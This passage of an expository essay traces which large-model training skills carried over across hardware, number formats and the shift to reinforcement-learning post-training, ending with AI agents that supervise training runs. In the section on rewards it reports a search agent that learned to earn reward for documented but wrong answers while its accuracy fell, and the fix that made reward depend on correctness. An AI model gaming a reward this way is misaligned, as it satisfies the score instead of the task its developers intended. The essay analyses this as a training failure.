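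How often to save a checkpoint is a matter of arithmetic. If saving takes C minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the team saves every T minutes, the fraction of time lost is about

C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in a failure, on average half an interval. Their sum is smallest when T = √(2CM). John Young published this rule in 1974 for ordinary computer programs.

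With Llama 3's failure rate and a save that takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10 per cent of its time. At 100,000 chips, the best interval is under eight minutes and the run loses about 26 per cent of its time. If the chips only have to pause for five seconds, that falls to 7 per cent. A full checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 840 GB, so engineers usually shorten the pause by copying the state to other memory and letting training continue while the copy is written to slower storage.

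Restarting takes time too. If each restart took ten minutes and failures came after every 30 minutes of work, restarts would take up a quarter of the time, not counting any lost steps. Operators of a cluster that size have to replace a failed machine quickly or keep the other machines working without it.

The SmolLM3 team had a small version of this problem. Each machine held its own copy of the 24-terabyte dataset, so a replacement had to copy the data before it could join. This took three hours from remote storage and an hour and a half from a neighbouring machine, so the team kept a spare with the data already loaded. At five or six failures a month, copying would have taken only about 1 per cent of the run's time, while a spare adds 2 per cent to the hardware. But the spare ran evaluations and development jobs while it waited, and nobody had to get up at night to start a copy.

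A crashed machine is easy to find. If a machine returns wrong numbers instead, engineers can run the same short calculation on every machine at once and look for the result that differs. A network fault shows up only in tests that use at least two machines. Engineers can test all the machines in pairs, then retest each member of a failing pair with a partner from a pair that passed. This takes two rounds even for 2,048 machines, if the fault appears every time. Intermittent faults need repeated tests, as the GeoGalactica team discovered.

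A slow machine can also waste a lot of compute, because all the others wait for it. Hugging Face tracked chip temperature, memory use and utilisation, with automatic alerts, but considered throughput the most important measure. It expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens a second and treated any lasting deviation as a warning. This must be a per-chip figure, since 384 chips at that speed would process 11 trillion tokens in about 24 days.

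Engineers can also compare throughput with the hardware's peak speed. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with three billion weights training at 13,750 tokens a second performs about 250 trillion operations a second, a quarter of an H100's peak of 989 trillion. The team had aimed for about 30 per cent, using a fuller count of operations that probably includes the attention scores. When the chips change, engineers only have to update the peak speed in the calculation.

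### How long frameworks last

Theano, from the University of Montreal, was an early library that computed gradients automatically. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Theano's developers announced two years later that they would stop major work on it. Facebook released PyTorch in 2017, and Google released JAX in 2018.

In Theano and early TensorFlow, the programmer described the whole calculation before the library compiled and ran it, so an engineer couldn't simply print a value halfway through. PyTorch runs each line as it reaches it. TensorFlow made this its default in 2019, and much of what people knew about debugging the older style became obsolete.

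Some of what engineers knew about compiled calculations in 2016 has become useful again for understanding problems with newer tools, though none of the old commands apply. JAX compiles whole functions, and PyTorch's torch.compile collects a series of operations and generates faster code for them. Using torch.compile takes one added line, and Hugging Face suggests trying it before writing any low-level code by hand.

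PyTorch has outlasted several generations of chips. For large runs, engineers also need a training framework that divides the work, and many such frameworks are built on PyTorch. Hugging Face compared four frameworks in its 2025 playbook.

| Framework | Used for | Lines of code, core and total | Ease of changing and debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Kimi K2, Nemotron | 93,000 and 269,000 | Hard for beginners |
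| DeepSpeed | BLOOM, GLM | 94,000 and 194,000 | Hard for beginners |
| TorchTitan | Tests by the PyTorch team | 7,000 and 9,000 | Moderate |
| Nanotron | StarCoder, SmolLM | 15,000 and 66,000 | Moderate |

The larger frameworks have more features and a longer track record in big runs, but someone debugging Megatron-LM's core has 13 times as much code to search as in TorchTitan's. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, built its own library by modifying a copy of TorchTitan. Knowledge of tensor or pipeline parallelism carries over between these frameworks, but familiarity with one framework's settings and known faults mostly doesn't.

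### Code written for one generation of chips

Nvidia's main training chips have changed every two or three years.

| Chip | Year announced | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | New format for fast matrix arithmetic | FlashAttention's best share of that peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16 | None given |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | BF16 | 73% (version 2) |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | FP8 | 75% (version 3) |
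| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | FP4 | 71% (version 4) |

The next generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

The last column covers FlashAttention, a kernel (a program that runs on these chips) for computing attention. It shows how quickly knowledge of a chip can lose value. On a sequence of 32,768 tokens, a single attention head produces over a billion scores, which take up 2 GB at 16 bits each. An H100's main memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. The small memories next to its processors together deliver about 31 terabytes a second, but each holds only 228 KB. A standard program writes all the scores to main memory and reads them back, while FlashAttention computes them in blocks that fit in the small memories and never stores the full table. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026),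 a survey, puts the original version at two to three times the speed of standard PyTorch code.

The softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, requires a sum over all the tokens, but FlashAttention processes them in blocks. Every version of it therefore keeps a running maximum score m and a running sum ℓ of exp(score − m). When a new block raises the maximum to m′, the program multiplies the old sum by exp(m − m′) and adds the new block's terms. Suppose two blocks contain one score each, 2 and 5. After the first block, m is 2 and ℓ is 1. After the second, m is 5 and ℓ is exp(−3) + 1, or about 1.05, so the second token gets 1/1.05, or 95 per cent, of the attention. The ordinary softmax gives the same answer.

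The best way to arrange the attention calculation on a chip has changed with each chip generation. FlashAttention-2 reached 50 to 73 per cent of the A100's peak, according to *FlashAttention 4*, a tutorial by the hosting company centron. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that FlashAttention-2 reached only 35 per cent on the H100, where ordinary matrix multiplication reached 80 to 90 per cent. It did not use the H100's new instructions, and it treated the work as a sequence of steps, although the H100 can move data, multiply matrices and do other arithmetic at the same time.

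The old code, version 2, used only 35 per cent of the H100's capacity, but it still ran about one and a half times as fast as it had at its best on the A100.

Shah and colleagues designed FlashAttention-3 around the softmax's exponentials, which the H100 calculates on a separate, much slower unit than the one that multiplies matrices. With the usual head size of 128, attention takes 512 matrix operations for every exponential. Each of the H100's processors does about 4,096 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix work. In FlashAttention-3, two groups of threads take turns, with one calculating exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion operations per second.

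The B200 does 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but still only 16 exponentials, according to the blog post *FlashAttention-4 and the Challenge of Asymmetric Hardware Scaling* (2026). The matrix operations and exponentials now take equally long, so overlapping them is no longer enough. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) redesigned the kernel again. Their version also calculates exponentials in software and skips the exp(m − m′) correction when it isn't needed. *FlashAttention-4* reports speeds up to 1.3 times those of Nvidia's own library.

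The redesigns came 20 months apart. Chips of the same generation can also differ. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels written for consumer Blackwell chips can't fully use data-centre Blackwell chips such as the B200, because the two supply data to their matrix units differently.

A model of how a chip works may stay useful for longer than code written for the chip. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) describes a simulator that its developers adapted from the H100's generation to the B200 by changing 11.3 per cent of its core. To run FlashAttention-3 on the simulated B200, they had to replace FlashAttention-3's basic operations for computing and moving data. The 11.3 per cent is only a rough indication, because they had no B200 to measure and checked the simulator against published speeds.

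Few people need this knowledge firsthand, because FlashAttention is a default in most training frameworks and most engineers get the new version with a software update. The people who write FlashAttention's code have to relearn part of their craft with each generation of chips.

### Number formats

A floating-point number uses some bits for its exponent, which sets the range, and others for its mantissa, which sets the precision. Each new format has changed what engineers must do to keep training stable.

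| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | No longer needed | Newly needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | | Loss scaling, a 32-bit copy of the weights, sums in 32 bits |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | Loss scaling | More care with small changes |
| FP8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | | A scale factor for each small block of values |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | | Smaller blocks and stricter rules for arranging them |

BF16's range made loss scaling unnecessary, but its low precision made it more important to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, which peaked at 0.0002 for SmolLM3. Adding that change to a BF16 weight of 0.1 would leave the weight unchanged, whereas the 32-bit copy is precise enough for such changes to accumulate.

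FP8 doubles the H100's peak speed but makes divergence more likely. DeepSeek-V3 was the first very large model publicly reported to have been trained in FP8, more than two years after Nvidia announced the chip. Its developers gave each run of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale factor, so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of all the others. Engineers who had used loss scaling with FP16 would have recognised the idea of shifting values into a format's range, but they now had to manage many scale factors instead of one.

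FP8 uses half as many bits as BF16, but training with it saved less than half the memory. Hugging Face counts 15 bytes per weight for DeepSeek-V3's recipe, compared with 20 for BF16 with 32-bit gradients. In early 2025 Hugging Face still called FP8 experimental but expected it to replace BF16 soon. Kimi K2, released later that year, used BF16.

Extreme values do more damage in four-bit formats than in formats with more bits. The usual FP4 format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. If a block contains one value of 60 and many near 1, the software divides every value in the block by 10 to make the 60 fit. The values near 1 become about 0.1 and round to zero. Because each block is scaled separately, smaller blocks reduce the number of values affected by an extreme one.

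The hardware's matrix-multiplication instructions require each block of numbers that share a scale factor to lie along the dimension being summed. In attention, one product sums over the entries of each query vector and another sums over tokens, so the software generally needs two differently scaled copies of the queries. *FLAMIA* (2026) avoids this by sharing one scale factor across 32 consecutive tokens and all the entries of their vectors. But the factor depends on the largest value in the group, so a later token can affect how the software rounds an earlier one. A language model must not use later text to predict earlier text, so engineers have to consider this effect, a concern that did not arise in BF16 training.

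### Whether better tools make the skill a commodity

A sceptic could say that knowledge of how to run large training jobs is becoming a commodity, because frameworks divide the models, libraries supply the kernels, and free guides explain the rest. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that the guide took over six months to write and drew on more than 4,000 experiments. The guide was meant to share experience that the big laboratories had mostly kept to themselves.

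Hugging Face wrote the guide, but it says problems on its own cluster began as soon as it launched the first batches of those experiments, and finishing them took a good deal of extra engineering. Later in 2025, SmolLM3's run hit the slow data loader and the tensor-parallelism bug. Both were in Nanotron, which Hugging Face's own comparison lists as proven in large runs. In 2026, Verma ran into an apparent barrier to training a mixture-of-experts model in FP8 that turned out to be an implementation detail. Verma was using one or a few chips, so framework faults also occur outside large clusters.

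These cases don't fully answer the sceptic. Hugging Face maintains its own framework, so it will find more of the framework's bugs than a team that only uses one. It also fixed the slow loader by replacing it with an older one derived from Megatron-LM, which suggests that mature software contains much of the necessary know-how. A team that trains a standard model with a mature framework, on chips the framework's developers have tested, may need little of this skill. Problems tend to start when something is new. The faulty tensor-parallel code, for example, never ran during SmolLM2's training because that model fitted on one chip.

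Employers still seem willing to pay for the experience. The Decoder reported in 2025 that people who had been through several large training runs often received substantial offers from competitors. These offers suggest that the tools had not yet made such people easy to replace, though, as with Flash, high pay doesn't prove that a skill will last.

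## What carried over when reinforcement learning became central

After 2024, AI laboratories moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers instead of from human-written text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor, o1.

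The shift to reinforcement learning is a natural test of which skills transfer, because the training recipe changed while engineers who had learned on pre-training runs mostly kept using the same transformers, chips and PyTorch. The test is rough, since nobody measured individual engineers' skills before and after. The evidence comes from which old methods still worked and which failures surprised people.

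### The loop and the group baseline

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The generator, a program built for fast text generation such as vLLM, writes a group of answers to each question and records the probability of every token it picks.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than expected.
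4. The trainer changes the weights so that tokens from the better answers become more probable and tokens from the worse ones less probable.
5. The system copies the new weights to the generator.

To calculate an advantage, the trainer needs to know what reward to expect. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict it, often as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in February 2024, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

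A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over its group. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If none or all of the eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

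If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of a correct answer | Groups that provide a signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 99% | 8% |

Verma advises using questions that the model gets right between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, which fits this calculation. Verma's first run did not follow this rule, and its reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Engineers had not been prepared for this by pre-training, where every token gives the model something to learn from, however hard the text is.

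GRPO also uses a safeguard from PPO. For each token, the trainer divides the new probability by the one recorded in step 1. If this ratio is outside a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, and the update would push it further out, the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

### When all the answers become alike

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. In pre-training, the text stays varied even as the model becomes more certain. In RL, the model trains on its own answers, so an approach that becomes improbable rarely appears again and has little chance of earning a reward. Eventually all the answers in a group are alike, and their advantages fall to zero.

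Verma's book records such failures in the most detail, from runs on one or a few chips. It has a single author who worked with small budgets, it has not been peer-reviewed, and many of its comparisons rest on one run. It is therefore better evidence that a failure can happen than that a remedy works in general.

In the first version of Verma's search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The next two versions added a bonus for high entropy, which failed to stop the collapse when it was small and led the model to produce noise when it was large. The fourth version raised the upper limit on the probability ratio, an idea from DAPO, a 2025 recipe. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only about 0.012 before its updates stop, so unlikely tokens gain probability slowly. The higher limit delayed the collapse but did not prevent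 it.

The fifth version used Clip-Cov, which blocks updates for the few tokens that are both unusually probable and unusually well rewarded, because these tokens narrow the model's choices the most. Entropy fluctuated, then drifted from about 0.73 towards 0.64. Verma first called 0.73 an equilibrium and later corrected this.

A larger model trained to fix software bugs had the same problem. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens. Clip-Cov and a small penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the fall, but Verma introduced them together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A later version stayed stable for 146 steps without learning much more, probably because the bugs were too hard for it.

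Low entropy alone is a poor reason to stop a run, because an improving model may also become more certain. Verma recommends stopping only if the rewards also no longer vary much and scores on separate questions have stopped rising. In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give this kind of monitoring to AI agents.

### A reward that the model can earn without being right

Pre-training gives the model a fixed target, the next token in the text. An RL reward is a program somebody wrote, and the model may learn to satisfy it in ways its author didn't intend.

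Verma's search agent earned points for a correct answer and for basing its answer on the documents it found. It lost points for searching too often, repeating searches and sending badly formed requests. The reward was the sum of these five parts, so the agent could still earn points for a wrong answer if it based that answer on the documents.

In Verma's detailed log, reward and accuracy first rose together. Accuracy then fell by about seven points between steps 500 and 1,000, and at step 1,302 the answers grew far too long and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the reward was at fault. In the introduction, Verma writes that the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which differs slightly from the log.

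The solution was to make the points for conduct depend on correctness:

reward = F + F × σ(F) × conduct

F is the F1 score for the answer, conduct is the sum of the other four parts, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + exp(−F)). If conduct is 0.4, a completely wrong answer earned 0.4 under the old sum but now earns nothing, while a fully correct answer now earns 1.29. One drawback is that a completely wrong answer also no longer loses points for wasteful searching. The formula also doesn't help a model that never gets an answer even partly right.

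Engineers with pre-training experience already knew that a model could be bad even when its training curve looked healthy, as happened with SmolLM3, so they were in the habit of checking separate scores. This habit still helped in reinforcement learning, but they also had to learn to check a reward function for ways a model could earn reward without doing the task as intended.

### Two programs that disagree about the same model

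The generator and the trainer load the same weights but run different code. They add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the mismatch as a ratio:

k = trainer's probability / generator's probability

If k is not 1, the trainer is in effect learning from answers that a slightly different model wrote.

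The generator and the trainer can assign very different probabilities to the same token even when the average difference is small. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found only a small average difference in each batch, but differences of up to 1.0, the largest possible, for extreme tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that one or a few tokens with large differences often triggered the collapse of a whole sequence. The generator might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while their probabilities for the other tokens in the answer differed by about 0.001. The LongCat team therefore filtered its data by the difference at each token.

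Another remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by k, usually with a cap. For the LongCat token, k is 0.025, so it hardly counts. This corrects the probability of the next token but not that of the text leading up to it. To correct the whole answer, the trainer would have to multiply all the tokens' ratios together, which compounds small errors. If the ratios vary randomly by 1 per cent over 10,000 tokens, their product will typically be off by a factor of 2.7.

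*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several other remedies, including making the two programs' calculations match bit for bit. It also cites Qi and colleagues, who argue that bfloat16 rounding can be the root cause and that using float16 in both programs greatly reduces the gap. Switching to float16 also stopped the loss spikes in Step 3.5 Flash.

Rounding may not fully explain the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training and that importance sampling can fail in long runs. It proposes lowering the learning rate on a schedule, much as the OPT team lowered it by hand. Both explanations could be right if rounding creates the mismatch and large updates widen it.

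Attempts to speed up generation can make the mismatch much worse. Verma compared compressed generators with the uncompressed model using KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, and set a limit of 0.05 per token. Storing both weights and activations in 8 bits gave 0.0055, well within the limit. Storing the generator's memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits gave 7.61, and storing the weights in 4 bits gave 6.86. Neither change made generation faster. A divergence of 7.61 means that probabilities typically differ by a factor of 2,000, so large that a fault in that set-up may be to blame. The test is still a good one, but a team that only serves a finished model to users would have less reason to run it.

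### Framework traps and lost versions

Many of Verma's failures came from outside the learning algorithm. In one early exercise, a 256-token limit on answer length cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024, about 3 per cent were cut off and the model nearly solved the task. In another run, Verma turned on a widely recommended setting that ignores cut-off answers. Most of the useful answers were long, so the setting discarded most of the batch and learning stalled.

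Some faults came from the frameworks. In one version of TRL, a library for RL post-training, the generator could pause to free memory and resume without receiving the new weights. The run continued without an error, but the reward did not change. Copying 27 GB of weights took only 0.019 seconds in Verma's tests, so an engineer trying to save time would have had little reason to examine that step. In veRL, another library, the trainer could count the blank padding after an unfinished answer as part of the answer.

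Results could also disappear after a software update. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the main model to check. With the same two models, the main model accepted 28.3% of proposed tokens in one test and 0.05% in a later test that used a newer version of the generator software. Verma had lost the original launch settings, so the update may not be the only cause. Verma now records the launch command along with the software versions.

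Knowledge of these traps may lose its value faster than any other skill in this history, since a single bug fix can make it useless. The habit of checking whether the generator answers the same question differently before and after a weight copy should stay useful much longer.

### What larger runs showed

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test whether the methods of pre-training research would work for RL. They trained mostly on mathematics, using a model with 8 billion weights, and borrowed the idea of a scaling curve. The share of correct answers can't exceed 1, so they used an S-shaped curve instead of the usual power law:

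R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

The formula shows why short tests can mislead. As an illustration, suppose two recipes both start at 0.20 with B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and needs 3,000. At 2,000 chip-hours the first leads by 0.44 to 0.33, but at 16,000 the second leads by 0.60 to 0.50. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer answers looked worse early on but reached higher ceilings. Pre-training engineers who were used to rejecting whatever lost a short test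 would have rejected both.

The mismatch between the generator and the trainer mattered in these runs too. Calculating the model's final layer in 32 bits in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. But removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model's performance, so the benefit depended on the rest of the recipe. Most of the evidence comes from held-out questions from the same source as the training questions, so it is a weaker guide to how well the models would do elsewhere.

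### What older reinforcement learning contributed

Before language models, researchers used deep reinforcement learning mainly for games and simulated robots. Advantage estimates, PPO's limits on updates, and importance sampling carried over from that work. Researchers also learned from it to distrust single runs. Verma recalls that Henderson and colleagues had shown about a decade earlier how much random seeds and differences in code could change deep-RL results.

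Some of the older experience was misleading. For questions with checkable answers, GRPO could drop PPO's second network, which had seemed a normal part of the method, and save a great deal of memory. An entropy bonus, a familiar way to encourage exploration, failed in two of Verma's versions. Rewarding intermediate steps is also familiar, but Verma cites work in which careless rewards for each turn made a tool-using agent up to 14 percentage points worse.

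The starting point also differed. A game-playing agent can begin with random moves in a simulator that is easy to restart. A language model has to produce some correct answers before RL can reinforce them, so Verma often starts with a short phase of training on worked examples. Engineers who had used the same code to act and to learn would have had no reason to expect the two steps to produce different probabilities.

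### New architectures under the old recipes

Leading models were also adopting mixture-of-experts architectures, which made the mismatch worse. A tiny difference in a router's input can send a token to a different expert, which changes the calculation abruptly. Verma compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a model that sends each token to eight of 128 experts. The first choice of expert changed for 31 per cent of tokens, and at least one of the eight changed for 87 per cent, even though the router was not compressed. For the most affected tokens, the two versions' probabilities differed by a factor of about 825.

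GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token, so a few tokens with extreme ratios can upset an update. GSPO, a 2025 method from the Qwen team, uses the geometric mean of the ratios across an answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one ratio of 825 raises this mean by only 0.7 per cent. But the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 then rarely limits the mean, so engineers have to find a new range. According to Verma, a wrong range for GSPO is one of the settings that can crash a run immediately. *FP8-RL* describes another solution, which is to record the experts the generator chooses and make the trainer use the same ones.

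The general method of scaling still worked when reinforcement learning became central. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to a mixture-of-experts model, its results followed the same kind of curve as the 8-billion-weight model's, and it overtook that model with a sixth of the RL compute. The 32-bit final layer helped the mixture-of-experts model, though the smaller model could do without it.

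Hybrid attention changed some estimates of how many tokens fit in memory. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, while a linear-attention layer keeps a summary of fixed size. Hybrid models mix the two, and Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each ordinary one. In Verma's tests of an ordinary model with 14 billion weights, one H100 could store about 245,000 tokens. That is enough for 239 answers of 1,024 tokens at once but only seven of 32,768, one short of a group of eight. If three-quarters of the layers stored only a small summary, the same memory would hold roughly four times as many tokens.

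Speculative decoding also behaved differently than expected. Published tests on ordinary models had suggested that it would make generation 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast when the model always picks the most probable token, and engineers expected much less benefit with the more random sampling that RL needs. On a hybrid Qwen model, Verma measured a speed-up of 1.27 times when always picking the most probable token, but random sampling reduced it only slightly, to 1.18 times. Verma tested one model on 50 prompts, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to the architecture.

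### What lasted, and how long the first recipes did

| Skill | What carried over | What engineers had to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Reading samples before training | Matching the difficulty to the model |
| Setting the learning rate | Lowering it when training becomes unstable | Starting 200 to 400 times lower than SmolLM3's pre-training did, by Verma's advice |
| Running small experiments | Comparing each change with a baseline | Estimating the ceiling before rejecting a slow starter |
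| Monitoring a run | Checking separate test scores | Watching entropy, the spread of rewards and the gap between programs |
| Choosing number formats | Using more digits where errors matter | Making two programs agree with each other |
| Saving time | Measuring which step is slowest | Speeding up generation, which takes most of the time |

The first RL recipes changed quickly. GRPO became widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and researchers soon proposed replacements for several of its parts.

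| Part of the GRPO recipe | Proposed replacement | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Equal limits on upward and downward changes | DAPO's higher upper limit | March 2025 |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Dr. GRPO, which leaves this out | March 2025 |
| Dropping a token's update once its ratio passes the limit | CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps the update | June 2025 |
| A separate ratio for every token | GSPO's single ratio per answer | July 2025 |

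The first revisions came two months after R1. In October, Khatri and colleagues changed only the loss in a simple recipe and found that CISPO and GSPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. DAPO's loss therefore had clear rivals within about four months of its release.

These dates exaggerate how much knowledge expired. In Khatri and colleagues' finished recipe, DAPO's loss reached about the same performance ceiling as CISPO, though it needed more compute. They also got similar results from three ways of scaling the advantages, including the original one and Dr. GRPO's. Verma's runs in July 2026 were still based on GRPO's central idea, comparing an answer with others to the same question, 29 months after DeepSeek published it.

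## AI agents that do the engineering

AI agents can now do much of the routine work in a reinforcement-learning run, such as monitoring entropy, restarting crashed jobs and fixing the program that scores answers. If they do it well, engineers' knowledge of how to do this work could lose value long before a new architecture makes it obsolete.

In one early attempt, an agent controlled only the learning rate. For *Interactive Training* (2025), Zhang, Lu and Deng fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old language model, starting with a learning rate 500 times their usual one. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini read a summary of the recent losses and chose to double, halve or keep the rate. It lowered the rate and the run recovered. A few lines of ordinary code could probably have done the same. Zhang, Lu and Deng warned that agents may have seen too few examples of such interventions to intervene reliably.

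### AutoRL

Tang and colleagues, at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and three universities, gave the eight agents in their system, AutoRL, much more to do. Four agents monitor the run. One follows losses and gradients, one reads the model's answers and rewards, one tracks test scores, and one looks for crashes and slow progress. When a monitor reports a problem, three other agents diagnose it separately, one looking for small adjustments, one for new methods, and one for errors in the code. They criticise one another's proposals for up to five rounds, test them on stored answers without using the training chips, and vote.

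The eighth agent approves, postpones or rejects the result. It can apply some changes while training continues, but for others it has to stop the run and resume from a checkpoint. People still choose the task, the budget and the test.

The criticism can catch bugs. In one discussion, an agent proposed to stop penalising answers cut off by the length limit. The reviewing agent noticed that the new code would also drop the repetition penalty if a lookup failed. The proposing agent fixed the code before it went into the run.

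In its longest test, AutoRL supervised the training of a coding agent for 14.7 days on 224 chips. The agent's success rate on software tasks rose from 52.29 per cent to a peak of 65.13 per cent, and was 63.20 per cent at the last measurement. Training failed 11 times. Seven failures came from calculations that produced invalid numbers, three from machine or network faults, and one from a mismatch between number formats.

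Tang and colleagues report that training resumed after every failure, but seven of the 11 recoveries were plain restarts from a checkpoint. The K2 Team's monitor made such restarts without a language model. In one of the other four recoveries, an agent moved the run to a new job, and in another it tightened the limits on the probability ratios. In the third, it cut the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000002 and switched parts of the model to 32-bit numbers. One of those switches caused the format mismatch, so the fourth repair was to undo it. Most of these repairs would have been familiar to an engineer from the OPT team. The 11 recoveries took about 14 hours in total, or 4 per cent of the run, not counting the steps that had to be repeated.

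This test had no comparison run, so nobody can say how much of the rise in the success rate was due to the agents. The same recipe with a simple restart script might have done nearly as well, or it might have kept failing at the same point.

### What the comparisons can and cannot show

The mathematics tests did include comparisons with a run that used a fixed GRPO recipe and a run supervised by Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Codex used the same language model as AutoRL but without the specialised roles. With a student model of four billion weights, AutoRL came first on all nine tests. On a set of 400 olympiad-style problems, its model scored 36.8 per cent, compared with 27.0 for the fixed recipe and 16.1 for Codex. Training under Codex also lowered the student model's score on a general-knowledge test from 55.9 per cent to 37.7.

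The results were less clear for a student model with 1.7 billion weights, where AutoRL tied with the fixed recipe on one test and did worse than Codex on two.

The study's most important gap is that no experienced engineer supervised a run under the same conditions, so it doesn't show whether AutoRL is as good as the people whose work it takes over. Each condition also had only one run. If such runs vary as much as Verma's did, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, two runs with the same setup would often differ by 7 points or more. Four of the five mathematics tests shared their questions with the set that the agents used to judge progress. The 400 olympiad-style problems were not in that set, so they are better evidence.

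Part of AutoRL's advantage came from repairing a grader that matched some multiple-choice answers wrongly, a fault the fixed recipe kept to the end. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues deliberately started with a crude grader and no penalty for drifting from the original model. AutoRL raised accuracy from 65.5 to 73.2 per cent with six changes, four of them to the grader, while accuracy in the unchanged run fell to 56.1 per cent. A careful engineer might have fixed the grader before the start. Still, the agents read answers and found out unaided why the grades were wrong, which is one of the more durable skills in evaluation.

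AutoRL's division into roles may matter less than the language model it runs on. When Tang and colleagues replaced the original model with GLM-5.2, AutoRL's best accuracy during training fell from 41.6 to 32.9 per cent. That is only three more correct answers out of 380 than Codex got with the original model, when it reached 32.1 per cent.

### 131 ideas and no new method

In the run with the four-billion-parameter student, the agents made 131 initial proposals. After merging and discussion, these led to 20 changes, four of which the agents later withdrew.

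| Kind of change | Proposed | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the grader or the data | 110 | 10 |
| Adjusting existing settings | 12 | 9 |
| Adding a term to the reward | 5 | 1 |
| Recording more measurements | 1 | 0 |
| Changing the learning rule | 3 | 0 |

All 20 changes refined the existing recipe, though some took persistence. The agents left the recipe alone for the first 100 steps, then corrected the grader and gradually raised an entropy bonus from 0.001 to 0.004. Accuracy, which had been stuck below 30 per cent, reached 41.6 per cent. An entropy bonus had failed in two of Verma's runs, so either the gradual increase or the other corrections helped, but the agents made the changes too close together to tell which.

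Tang and colleagues conclude that agents can refine a recipe but struggle to invent a new one. This may be partly because the agents had to rank proposals by the strength of the evidence, the risk, how easily they could be reversed and the cost of interrupting training. A new learning rule would do badly on nearly all of these criteria. Of the three proposed, two lost to less disruptive changes and one failed its checks. An engineer in charge of an expensive run would probably have made the same decisions and tried the new rules elsewhere first. The result is good evidence that agents can maintain a run, but weaker evidence that they can't invent new recipes.

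### What the laboratories say about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the share of their own engineering that agents do. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and both companies sell the agents.

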